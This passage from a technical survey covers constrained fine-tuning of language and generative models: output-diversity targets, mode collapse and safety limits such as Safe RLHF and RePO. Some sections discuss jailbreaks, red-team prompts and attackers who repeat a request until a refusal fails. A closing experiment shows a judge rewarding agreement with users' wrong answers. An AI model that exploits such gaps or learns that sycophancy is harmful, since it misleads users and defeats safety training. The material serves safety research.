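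A single multiplier for all prompts gives some protection against such mistakes. Suppose a model portrays chief executives as women 10% of the time, and a developer multiplies the odds by 9 to reach 50%. If the base model shows women in 0.1% of its pictures of wartime infantry, the same factor raises the share only to 0.9%. A 50% target for that prompt would require a factor of 999. But a single multiplier applies equally whether a low share reflects historical fact or a stereotype. If the base model portrayed mechanics as women 1% of the time, the multiplier would raise their share only to about 8%, even though a story about a mechanic doesn't require a man.

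## Diversity as a constraint on how often each kind of output appears

Developers can also set shares for kinds of output that have nothing to do with people, such as types of joke, proof or protein. They often need to do this after training a language model on tasks with checkable answers. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), the model then gets more problems right on its first attempt but often solves fewer than before when it can make many attempts. Dymetman notes that with many attempts it sometimes solves fewer than the base model. Extra attempts help less when they resemble the first one. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, and researchers disagree about its cause.

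### Collapse at the optimum

One explanation is that training does exactly what its objective asks. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues study the model that KL-regularised reward maximisation would produce if training worked perfectly. That model is an exponential tilt of the base model, so for any two outputs x and y,

log(p(x)/p(y)) = log(a(x)/a(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β.

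Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the base model tells the same pun 90% of the time and the same funny story 10%. If both earn the same reward, the last term is zero, and the optimum keeps the pun at 90% whatever the value of β. But if a reward model scores one slightly higher, a small β magnifies the difference.

| β | Share of puns, equal rewards | Pun scores 0.02 more | Story scores 0.02 more |
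|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 91.7% | 88.1% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 98.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.001 | 90% | all but 1 in 4.4 billion | 1 in 54 million |

An even split requires the story to score higher and β to be about 0.009. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, an error of 0.02 in a learned score could determine which joke every user gets.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every output that scores above some threshold. It takes the good output in a batch with the highest probability under the base model a, called z, and gives each good output x the reward r(z) + β·(log a(z) − log a(x)). At β = 0.1, the story would get 0.1·log 9 ≈ 0.22 more reward than the pun. This exactly cancels the base model's preference, so the optimum is half puns and half stories. Small differences in score above the threshold also stop mattering.

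In one test, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the runs without MARA ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model gave more often. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often.

The results on creative chat requests were less clear. MARA raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.9 to 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning stayed at about 0.19, below the base model's 0.22.

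MARA's target gives every good text the same probability, but not every kind of text the same share. If there were 99 acceptable puns for every acceptable story, 99% of the jokes would still be puns. MARA also removes the base model's tendency to produce the more natural good texts more often. If the reward model mistakenly rates a strange text as good, that text becomes as likely as the best joke.

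### Collapse during training

The optimum can't explain every result in the test with 1 and 2. With equal rewards it keeps the base model's preference for 1, so a run that ended up always answering 2 had not reached it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at what happens on the way. They analyse gradient ascent on the average reward, with no KL term, for a model that has one adjustable number per outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax function. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and its reward exceeds the current average by Aᵢ, then

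d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ.

Two equally good outcomes have the same A. As long as A is positive, the more common outcome gets the larger update, which widens the gap between their probabilities.

For example, suppose a model starts with 45% puns, 5% stories and 50% unacceptable answers, and both kinds of joke earn a reward of 1. Solving the equations shows that the ratio of puns to stories rises from 9:1 to 25:1 by the time 90% of answers are acceptable, and to 80:1 by the time 99% are. At the KL-regularised optimum, the ratio would still be 9:1.

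Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm. If each update changed an outcome's log-probability in proportion to A alone, as natural gradient methods do in this simple model, the ratio between the probabilities of equally good outcomes would stay the same. The narrowing in this example therefore comes from ordinary gradient ascent, not from using average reward as the objective. The warning still matters in practice because most developers use ordinary gradients.

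The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency. A reward of 1 becomes 20 for a story that appears 5% of the time and 2.2 for a pun that appears 45% of the time. Stories get fewer updates, but each is larger, so the two effects cancel. The model's output probabilities end up proportional to the original rewards, which here means half puns and half stories.

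Small errors in the reward then have small effects. Rewards of 1 and 0.98 give shares of 50.5% and 49.5%. But shifting every reward by the same amount now changes the shares, which it doesn't in KL-regularised training. Subtracting 0.9 from both rewards would change the shares to 56% and 44%.

This remedy in effect sets a target share for each outcome. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, derive rewards that move a model towards stated shares. One such reward is the target share divided by the current share, minus 1. If the targets are proportional to the original rewards, this reward is the same as inverse probability scaling, apart from constants.

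Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model should find every hypothesis that fits limited evidence. The share of valid hypotheses found rose from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44% with their method for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions.

Both groups also tested their methods on drug design, but the results are hard to compare. On the stricter of two tasks, an existing method called REINVENT found 100 good molecules within about 1,400 evaluations in GX-Chen's tests, but found only one within 5,000 evaluations in Sinha's. Much of the improvement that Sinha and colleagues report on that task, from 1 molecule to 1,478, may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

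The two groups agree that too little exploration isn't the root cause, and both change the objective so that its optimum is a model with varied outputs. For outputs with equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues find that the optimum preserves the base model's probability ratios, while Sinha and colleagues find that training widens them. Both can be right, because the first result describes the optimum with a KL term and the second describes training without one. Of the two remedies, MARA requires the base model's probability for each text, while inverse probability scaling requires a rule for deciding when two texts count as the same outcome.

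Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead blame the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises, because that direction penalises a model only lightly for missing some good outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues reject this as a general explanation, because the direction affects the optimum only when the network can't represent the target.

### Stating the shares directly

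Developers who know what mix of outputs they want can specify it as a constraint instead of relying on a reward to produce it. Kulkarni and colleagues first trained a four-billion-parameter model to write solutions to maths problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French about equally often. Further training that rewarded only correctness, regardless of language, made it write mostly in Chinese on grade-school problems and mostly in Spanish on competition problems.

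Adding a reward for under-used languages kept each language's share of answers close to equal. Across maths and a similar test with five programming languages, the models trained with targets were typically 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than those trained for correctness alone. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if a model is better in some languages than in others. A model trained this way can also stop using a language altogether, because when no answer in a group uses it, none can be rewarded for doing so. In some runs, a language that should have been common fell below 2% of answers.

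Proteins designed with models such as Genie2 vary less than natural ones, partly because users deliberately reduce the random noise during sampling so that more of the structures are physically plausible. In particular, few designs contain many beta strands, the stretches that line up to form sheets. Smith and colleagues used the shares of helices and strands in natural proteins as targets. CGM-relax reduced the divergence between Genie2's mix and nature's nearly fivefold, and for a larger model, ESM3, it reduced the divergence by more than half.

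Training towards the targets made more designs fail a plausibility check, but far fewer than adding randomness did. Genie2's failure rate was 14% after this training and 74% when the researchers raised the noise instead. Raising ESM3's sampling temperature produced a failure rate of 97%. Targets can therefore add the specific variety that is missing, whereas noise makes all unlikely structures more common, including impossible ones.

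Smith and colleagues' image model also came closer to drawing six wild animals equally often. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101, which means that about 31% of the original model's pictures would have needed a different animal to make the shares equal, compared with 10% after training. Their other algorithm, CGM-reward, did not reduce the imbalance.

The pictures got somewhat worse. Their Fréchet inception distance from real photographs, a standard measure on which lower is better, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. The researchers compared the new model's pictures with photographs balanced across the animals, so the change in shares doesn't explain the increase. Some pictures blended several animals, and others showed animals outside the six. A constraint on labels does little to prevent blends, because a creature that is part fox and part wolf may still be labelled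 a fox.

### Variety within each kind

Equal shares of foxes and lions don't make the foxes differ from one another, because the I-projection leaves the relative probabilities within each kind unchanged. Meeting a target can even reduce overall variety. Suppose a model's puns are all different, but its stories are all the same and make up 10% of its jokes. Two users then have about a 1% chance of getting the same joke. Raising the share of stories to 50% increases that chance to 25%.

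An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the same limit. An agent on a grid could reach two equally good destinations, one by 35 routes and the other by 7. Ordinary training with an entropy bonus sent it to the first destination nearly every time. With inverse probability scaling, the agent kept going to both destinations but still took only a few routes to each.

A developer can set a minimum entropy without listing the kinds of output. But entropy counts different wordings of the same joke as different outputs. A model that tells one joke in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 6.9 nats, while a model that tells 50 equally likely jokes, each in a fixed wording, has only 3.9. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus also can't specify proportions, so a developer can't use one to get 70% of one kind and 30% of another.

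Measuring the similarity between pairs of outputs comes closer to what people usually mean by variety. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes a reward based on this measure for a model that rewrites training examples. An embedding model turns each rewrite into a vector, and the distance between two rewrites is (1 − cosine similarity)/2. Each rewrite is rewarded for how much it adds to the diversity of the set. Only rewrites that are faithful to the task count, so the model can't gain reward by writing nonsense, and a trivial rewording adds little because its vector is close to the original's.

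Average distance can be high even when a model's outputs have little variety. For independent draws it can't exceed 0.5, and a model can reach that maximum with just two texts, each produced half the time, if their vectors point in opposite directions. The score also misses differences that the embedding model doesn't capture. For example, two proofs that use the same vocabulary but different ideas may have vectors that are close together.

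Developers can combine the approaches by setting shares for the kinds they care about and limiting the average similarity within each kind. This limit passes the mixture test if the shares are fixed and similarity is measured by cosine. The model with only one story would have violated this limit.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

Variety within a kind is not a problem when each kind is a complete answer, such as heads or tails in a coin flip. Arabi and colleagues studied such cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the one that gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt asked for 0.005. For five of six families of distributions, the model could correctly state the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time, yet its samples were far off, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Training with the witness advantage reduced the probability of heads to 0.041, which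 is still about eight times the target.

They also tested the model on five families absent from its training, such as the highest of several dice. They measured the total variation distance from the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Method | Median excess error | MMLU | IFEval |
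|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage removed 36% of the error on unfamiliar families without harming general ability, even though the temperature method had the benefit of being given each target. Supervised training did almost as well on those families but badly damaged the model's other skills.

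For new parameters in most of the families used in training, the witness advantage reduced the error by 67%, and supervised training reduced it by more. The model therefore seems to have learned something general about sampling, although most of its skill is specific to the families it was trained on. The prompts for the new families listed the valid outcomes, which might have made the task easier, but three quarters of the improvement remained when Arabi and colleagues removed the lists.

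### Matching the spread of opinion

The same method can make a model answer survey questions in the same proportions as a population. Arabi and colleagues trained the model on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results from different countries, and on draws from urns of coloured balls. Each prompt gave the proportions and asked for one answer. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on test prompts for these two tasks, and 61% to 72% on a task not used in training, about the book preferences of demographic groups.

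Simulating a population is harder when the prompt doesn't give the share of each answer. In another test, the model had to infer the shares from context, such as a respondent's country or the balls in an urn, and training reduced the error by 56% to 69%. The urn prompts contained all the information needed, so this result only partly measures whether the model knows what people in a country think. Training also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points, more than chance would explain.

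Matching the real shares of opinion makes sense when a researcher tests a questionnaire on 1,000 simulated respondents. If 30% of a country disagrees with a statement, about 300 of the simulated respondents should disagree with it.

Matching the distribution of views in a population is often wrong for a person who wants an answer for themselves. Suppose 30% of a country believes a false claim about a vaccine. A model that reproduced this share would tell three in ten users that the claim is true. Even on a question without a settled answer, such as whether to lower the voting age, each user would get one view at random, with no sign that others exist. Someone who asked twice might get opposite answers.

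Random draws might still be better than giving hundreds of millions of people the same opinion, which could push many of them towards it. Answers that match the existing spread of opinion would at least not favour one side overall. But the model can avoid both problems by describing the main views in every answer and saying how common each one is, which a reward can score on a single output. Random draws are more useful when a user wants one suggestion and many would do equally well, such as a name for a story character.

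## Safety: a limit on the average or on every output

A single harmful answer can do damage, whereas a lack of variety shows up only across many outputs. The obvious safety requirement is therefore pointwise, meaning that no output may be harmful. Most safety training instead limits average harmfulness, because developers can estimate an average from samples but cannot inspect every answer a model might give.

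### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) first formulated the problem as finding the most helpful model whose every answer to every prompt has a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost to at most −d instead and used the margin d to control how often harmful answers occur.

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on two kinds of human judgement. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they also ranked answers to the same prompt by how harmful they were. The model learns from the rankings to give the more harmful answer of a pair a higher cost, and from the labels to give harmful answers costs above 0 and harmless ones costs below 0.

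Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, they also red-teamed the current model, attacking it with prompts and adding the ones that worked to the training set. On the test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Adjusting the weight on cost during training worked better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

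A limit on average cost can remove most harmful answers in practice, but it doesn't guarantee this. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though one of them is unsafe. The margin d helps only if the developer knows how low costs can go. Suppose harmful answers cost 5 and the safest answers cost −10. With no margin, up to 67% of answers can be harmful, and a margin of 9.25 reduces this to 5%. If the safest answers can cost −20, the same margin allows up to 43%.

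### What a cost of −10 means

One problem with limiting the average cost is the scale on which cost is measured. The ranking part of the training assumes that annotators call answer y more harmful than answer z with probability 1/(1 + exp(C(z) − C(y))), where C is the cost. If two answers cost −10 and −5, annotators should pick the second as more harmful 99.3% of the time. The 5-point gap measures how reliably people can tell the answers apart, not how much harm either would do. Both may be harmless, yet in the average the first answer's extra 5 points can offset a harmful answer elsewhere.

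If a developer trains on rankings alone, the data don't determine which costs fall on the safe side of zero, because adding the same number to the cost of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted rankings. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by requiring the average safety score to exceed the original model's by a stated margin, so any number added to the scores of all the answers to a prompt cancels out. Because the requirement applies to the average, very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

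### Counting only the unsafe part

Peng and colleagues remove the credit for being very safe. They replace the cost C with max(C, 0), which is 0 for every safe answer, and require

E[max(C, 0)] = 0.

In their example, the average of max(C, 0) is 2.5, so the model fails.

Requiring the average of max(C, 0) to be 0 is still a moment constraint. The feature can't be negative, so its average is 0 only if every output the model can produce has a cost of at most 0. The requirement that all biographies be about sports worked the same way, with its target set at the highest value the feature could take. The original limit therefore failed because its cost let good answers offset bad ones and its threshold was well above the lowest possible cost, not because it used an average. The threshold still matters with the new feature, because raising it from 0 to 0.05 would allow 1% of answers to have a cost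 of 5, or half of them to have a cost of 0.1.

Peng and colleagues call their training method rectified policy optimization (RePO). It scores every answer on helpfulness and penalizes unsafe answers for how unsafe they are. The weight on the penalty rises after every batch that contains an unsafe answer, and it never falls. The usual theory of multipliers assumes that some model stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because the limit is 0 and the average can't be negative. The weight could keep growing, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

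The first test of both methods used the model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit made the model no safer, because it already met that limit. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The next comparison used two models that started out mostly unsafe.

| | Alpaca-7B: average cost | Alpaca-7B: safe answers | Alpaca-7B: safe according to GPT-4 | Llama 3.2-3B: safe answers | Llama 3.2-3B: safe according to GPT-4 |
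|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B has an average cost far below 0, yet more than 9% of its answers are unsafe. RePO gives fewer than half as many unsafe answers, and its answers also score higher for helpfulness. The "safe answers" columns may overstate RePO's safety, because RePO was trained against the same cost model that later judged its answers. GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts and was much harsher on every model, but also rated RePO well ahead.

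### What a finite penalty achieves

Because RePO caps its penalty, it doesn't enforce its own constraint exactly, and some violation remains. The constraint sets a target at the edge of what is possible, and only an infinite penalty multiplier would enforce such a target exactly.

The simplest feature is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. With KL coefficient β, a penalty of w for each harmful answer multiplies the odds of harm by exp(−w/β), so λ = −w/β in the exponential tilt. The table applies the same penalty to two prompts. The base model answers the first, a risky question, harmfully 10% of the time. It answers the second, a jailbreak worded to get around a model's safety training, harmfully 99.9% of the time.

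| Penalty divided by β | Harmful answers to the risky question | Harmful answers to the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,300 | 87% |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 | 4.3% |
| 11.6 | 1 in a million | 0.9% |
| 20 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 1 in 490,000 |

The rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses a finite multiplier to limit average cost and describes this limit as a soft constraint.

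Rewarding helpfulness can weaken the penalty, because a full answer to a dangerous question does what the user asked and may receive more reward than a refusal. With β at 0.1 and a penalty of 1.16, the table gives a harmful-answer rate of one in a million. If harmful answers to the risky question also receive 0.5 more for helpfulness, the effective penalty falls to 0.66 and the rate rises to about 1 in 6,600.

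RePO's penalty is also proportional to the cost, so it has little effect on slightly unsafe answers. With a weight of 5 on cost and β = 1, an answer with a cost of 2 becomes 22,000 times less likely relative to a safe one, but an answer with a cost of 0.1 becomes only 1.6 times less likely. That may be a defect, depending on whether a cost of 0.1 means a small harm or just a doubtful case.

For an ideal distribution, eliminating harmful answers takes barely more divergence from the base model than making them very rare. If 10% of the base model's answers are harmful, cutting the rate to one in a million takes a divergence of 0.10535 nats, and removing all harmful answers takes 0.10536. Staying close to the base model is therefore no reason to stop at one in a million. In practice, reaching zero is hard because a network has to learn the distribution and the cost model makes mistakes.

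### One multiplier for each prompt

The table also shows that a single multiplier works poorly when prompts differ in difficulty. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, which keeps rising while the model violates the limit on that example.

Suppose a model should refuse harmful requests at least 95% of the time. It currently refuses one request 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. A single multiplier that brings the average to 95% multiplies the odds of refusal by about 890 for both. The model then refuses the first request 99.99% of the time, more often than required, but the second only 90% of the time. With separate multipliers, the odds rise by a factor of 2.1 for the first and 1,881 for the second, and both reach 95%.

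In their safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter model that was helpful but unsafe. They trained it to stay as close as possible to the original model on ordinary instructions, while requiring the probability of refusal to be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe one. The limit on refusing safe prompts stops the model from becoming safe by refusing everything.

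The worst 5% of violations on test prompts averaged 0.09 with separate multipliers, compared with 0.31 for a limit on the average and 0.32 for a fixed penalty. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project then evaluated answers to another set of prompts.

| Method | Harmless answers | Divergence on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit, first setting | 53% (±10) | 0.37 |
| Average limit, second setting | 78% (±30) | 5 |
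| Fixed penalty | 71% (±9) | 1.9 |
| One multiplier per example | 96% (±2) | 0.2 |

The model with separate multipliers also refused every unsafe prompt in another test. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for other methods at the same refusal rate.

The low divergence is surprising. At the same threshold, a limit on the average is looser than a limit on each prompt, because every model that meets the limit on each prompt also meets it on average. The best model under the average limit should therefore be at least as close to the original. Hounie and colleagues attribute the result to a single multiplier penalising some inputs too much. That can't fully account for it if training finds the optimum for each problem, so some of the gain probably comes from the training method. Their method adds a term that grows with the square of the violation, which they found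 works better than the standard approach.

Hounie and colleagues tested whether a developer could get the same result by tightening the average limit. They used another task, in which a model ranks passages for a search query and must score the relevant passage above the irrelevant ones by a set margin. Tighter limits and larger fixed penalties improved results on queries the model was already handling well or only slightly badly, but barely changed the worst failures.

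Hounie and colleagues call these constraints "pointwise", but the safety constraint applies to each prompt, not to each answer. It sets a minimum probability of refusal, which is an average over the answers to that prompt. With a 95% threshold, a user who sends the same request 20 times can have a 64% chance of getting past the refusal at least once. The separate multipliers exist only for training examples, so the network has to generalise to new prompts from the ones it has seen. It did so on the test prompts, but they leave a theory of when it will generalise for later work.

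Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, and their multipliers would then keep growing until they outweighed everything else. To prevent this, Hounie and colleagues offer a version that lets each example violate its limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. At two settings of the penalty, models trained this way gave 77% and 60% harmless answers and stayed even closer to the original model.

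### Constraining the whole range of costs

A developer can look at the whole distribution of costs instead of treating prompts separately. First-order stochastic dominance compares a model with a reference at every cost threshold, so no number of very safe answers can offset extra harm at the top of the scale. The relaxed version that Chittepu and colleagues used in training is quite different. They sort each model's costs, compare them percentile by percentile, and require the improvements to add up to at least 10.

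The total leaves out the percentiles that got worse. Suppose every answer of the reference model has a cost of 0, while 90% of the new model's answers have a cost of −20 and 10% have a cost of 500. The improvements average 18 over all answers, so the new model passes, although its average cost is 32 and its worst answers are much worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed constraint doesn't guarantee dominance by itself, but report that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

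They can also give some percentiles more weight than others. Equal weights make the comparison closest to one of average costs, while putting all the weight on the highest percentiles restricts it to the worst answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter model three times with each of seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The first test used prompts from BeaverTails, which also supplied the training data. The second used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

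| Weighting | Safe answers on BeaverTails | HarmBench: wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench: losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around one percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Highest percentiles only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang (a formula for pricing risk) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

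Safe RLHF gave safe answers to 93% of the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 55% for the model before safety training. Most differences from Safe RLHF are small, and some are smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest pattern is that equal weights bring no advantage, while giving worse answers more weight mostly helps, including on unfamiliar prompts. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, so the comparisons between models are more informative than the exact percentages, which depend on a zero point that the rankings don't fix.

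The model trained on the highest cost percentiles had lower costs there than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and it lost more often on helpfulness.

### Being confident about the average

Training can also miss its limit by chance, because it sees only a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit. They then calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost of m answers to the prompts they set aside:

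average cost + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the confidence required. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model at all, and the developer can fall back on the old one.

With a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of 30 training runs produced a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee but is not strong evidence for it, since a method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 runs. In another experiment, with one run per setting, Safe RLHF met average limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five.

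The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model can pass while many of its answers are unsafe. If half of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test answers and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average is about −2.35. The model passes a limit of 0, although half its answers are unsafe. A developer could instead apply the test to the share of harmful answers, given enough samples to detect rare harms.

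### The case for limiting the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) defend limits on the average in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They argue that enforcing safety for each sample would mean constraining the worst possible response, which leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". If training follows the worst answer in each batch, a single scoring error can determine the whole update.

This objection applies more strongly to some methods than others. RePO averages the excess cost over a batch, so no single answer dominates the average unless its cost is enormous. But false alarms are a problem for any rule that covers every output. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. Safe RLHF's cost model rated an answer as unsafe even though it only advised calling a locksmith or waiting. The model made the same mistake with a refusal to help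 someone get into government databases, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous". A strict rule based on this cost model would forbid the refusal. If the rule instead allowed up to 1% of answers to be flagged, a wrongly flagged answer that made up 0.1% of outputs would use a tenth of the allowance and could still be permitted.

Pandit and colleagues propose a fixed penalty on the average cost that applies only to the part above the limit. If the average reward can vary by at most R between models, a weight of R/ε makes the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε larger than R, so no gain in helpfulness could make up for it. They prove a bound of this form. The weight becomes very large when ε is small; if R is 10 and ε is one in a million, the weight is ten million. In their experiments, they use a moderate weight and check the results.

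Limits on the average suit faults that are tolerable when rare, such as a rude tone or an unnecessary refusal. They are harder to defend for jailbreaks, where Pandit and colleagues write that guarantees for each instance are essential, though their own method limits the average.

### When users choose the prompts

An average over prompts assumes a particular mix of prompts, and users may send a different one. A model with a jailbreak that works every time can meet a limit of one harmful output in a million if the developer expects the jailbreak in only one prompt in ten million. If someone then posts the jailbreak online and it comes to make up one in a thousand prompts, the rate of harmful outputs rises to at least one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit, although the model hasn't changed.

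A limit on the average gives some protection against small shifts in the mix of prompts. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common as the developer assumed, the rate of harm can rise at most k-fold. But an attacker isn't bound by k and can send a single prompt over and over, making it the whole mix. A limit that holds for every possible mix therefore has to hold for every prompt.

Both papers that offer statistical guarantees for an average acknowledge that users' prompts may differ from those used to develop the method. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues assume that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use, but warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, or that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* notes that its multiplier may be sensitive to differences between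 users' prompts and those used to set it.

An experiment by Pandit and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. On 500 ordinary prompts, Safe RLHF's answers were mostly both safe and helpful. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, 98 of its answers were unsafe, compared with 14 (about one in nine) for the model that Pandit and colleagues trained. They judged the answers with their own cost model, which they had trained partly on jailbreaks. They had also changed both the cost model and the objective, so the result doesn't show that the improvement came from their form of penalty.

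Developers can shift the assumed mix of prompts towards those that attackers use. Safe RLHF did this by adding successful red-team attacks before each new round of training. This protects against attacks that resemble the ones the researchers found. A limit for every prompt would cover more attacks, but training can impose it only on prompts in the training set, and attackers look for prompts outside that set.

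### One in a million at a billion outputs

A limit on the rate of harmful outputs can hold exactly for every prompt and still permit a great deal of harm. At a rate of one in a million, a service that produces a billion outputs a day produces about 1,000 harmful ones, or 365,000 a year. If the failures are independent, the daily number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. A user who runs the same prompt a million times to get a harmful answer also has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

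Whether a thousand harmful outputs a day is acceptable depends on what they contain. Insults at that rate would be a nuisance, but even one set of working instructions for a nerve agent per year could be a catastrophe. At a billion outputs a day, the rate would have to be below 1 in 365 billion to expect fewer than one a year. A feature that counts both kinds of output as 1 lets the developer trade one for the other, so severe harms need a separate limit.

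For the worst harms, developers don't have to rely on training alone. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after the model answers. A program that discards every output a classifier flags enforces a pointwise rule, to the extent that the classifier is accurate. If the classifier misses one harmful output in a hundred, and its errors are independent of the model's, the 1,000 harmful outputs a day become 10. But attackers will look for prompts on which both the model and the classifier fail.

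## Checking a constraint with imperfect classifiers and limited samples

If a constraint sets the share of biographies that are about women, a classifier usually decides which ones are. Training brings the share measured by the classifier to the target, but the true share may differ. Even a perfect classifier can check only a sample of the outputs, and the result applies only to the conditions under which the sample was drawn.

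### Half reported, a quarter true

Suppose 10% of a base model's biographies are truly about women. A classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it flags 17% of all biographies. The developer projects the model onto the constraint that the classifier flag 50%.

| | Base model | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Women, flagged | 8% | 23.5% |
| Women, missed | 2% | 1.2% |
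| Men, wrongly flagged | 9% | 26.5% |
| Men, not flagged | 81% | 48.8% |

Only 24.7% of the new model's biographies are about women. The projection multiplies the probability of every flagged text by 2.94, including the false positives, which already outnumbered the true positives in the original model's outputs. Even if the target were raised to 100%, so that the classifier flagged every output, only 47% of the biographies would be about women.

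The usual correction for classifier error makes the estimate less accurate here, because the projection has changed the error rates. The classifier now wrongly flags 35% of men's biographies instead of 10%, since the model produces more of the men's biographies that it misclassifies. A developer using the original error rates might calculate that a reported 50% means a true share of (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 57%.

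The projection doesn't change the share of women within each group, which is 47.1% for flagged texts and 2.4% for the others. A developer can estimate these two numbers by having people label some texts from each group, then use them as the feature in place of 1 and 0. The average of the new feature equals the true share of women, as long as no other constraint separates the women from the men within a group. A target of 40% now produces a true share of 40%, with the classifier flagging 84% of texts. A target of 50% has no solution because the feature never exceeds 0.471, so the search for the multiplier would fail instead of wrongly appearing to succeed.

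To reach 50%, the developer needs a feature that separates women from men better. Suppose the developer adds a second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes. Then 7.3% of the base model's biographies are flagged by both classifiers, and 88% of those are about women. Requiring 55% of outputs to be flagged by both brings the true share of women to 50%. But two classifiers trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, the same requirement would bring the true share to only 27%.

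### Which outputs people should label

Labels on the base model's outputs can miss the errors that matter most, because training may make a rare kind of output common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 58 trivia questions. For each question, the user had stated a wrong answer, and the model could give either that answer or the correct one. The same language model was the judge and was instructed to reward agreement with the user.

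The model originally gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. An exact exponential tilt towards the judge's score, with a multiplier of 4, raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then labelled 256 answers drawn from the original model and replaced the judge's score with the truth for those answers. The error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labelled answers were correct and gave no information about the judge's mistakes.

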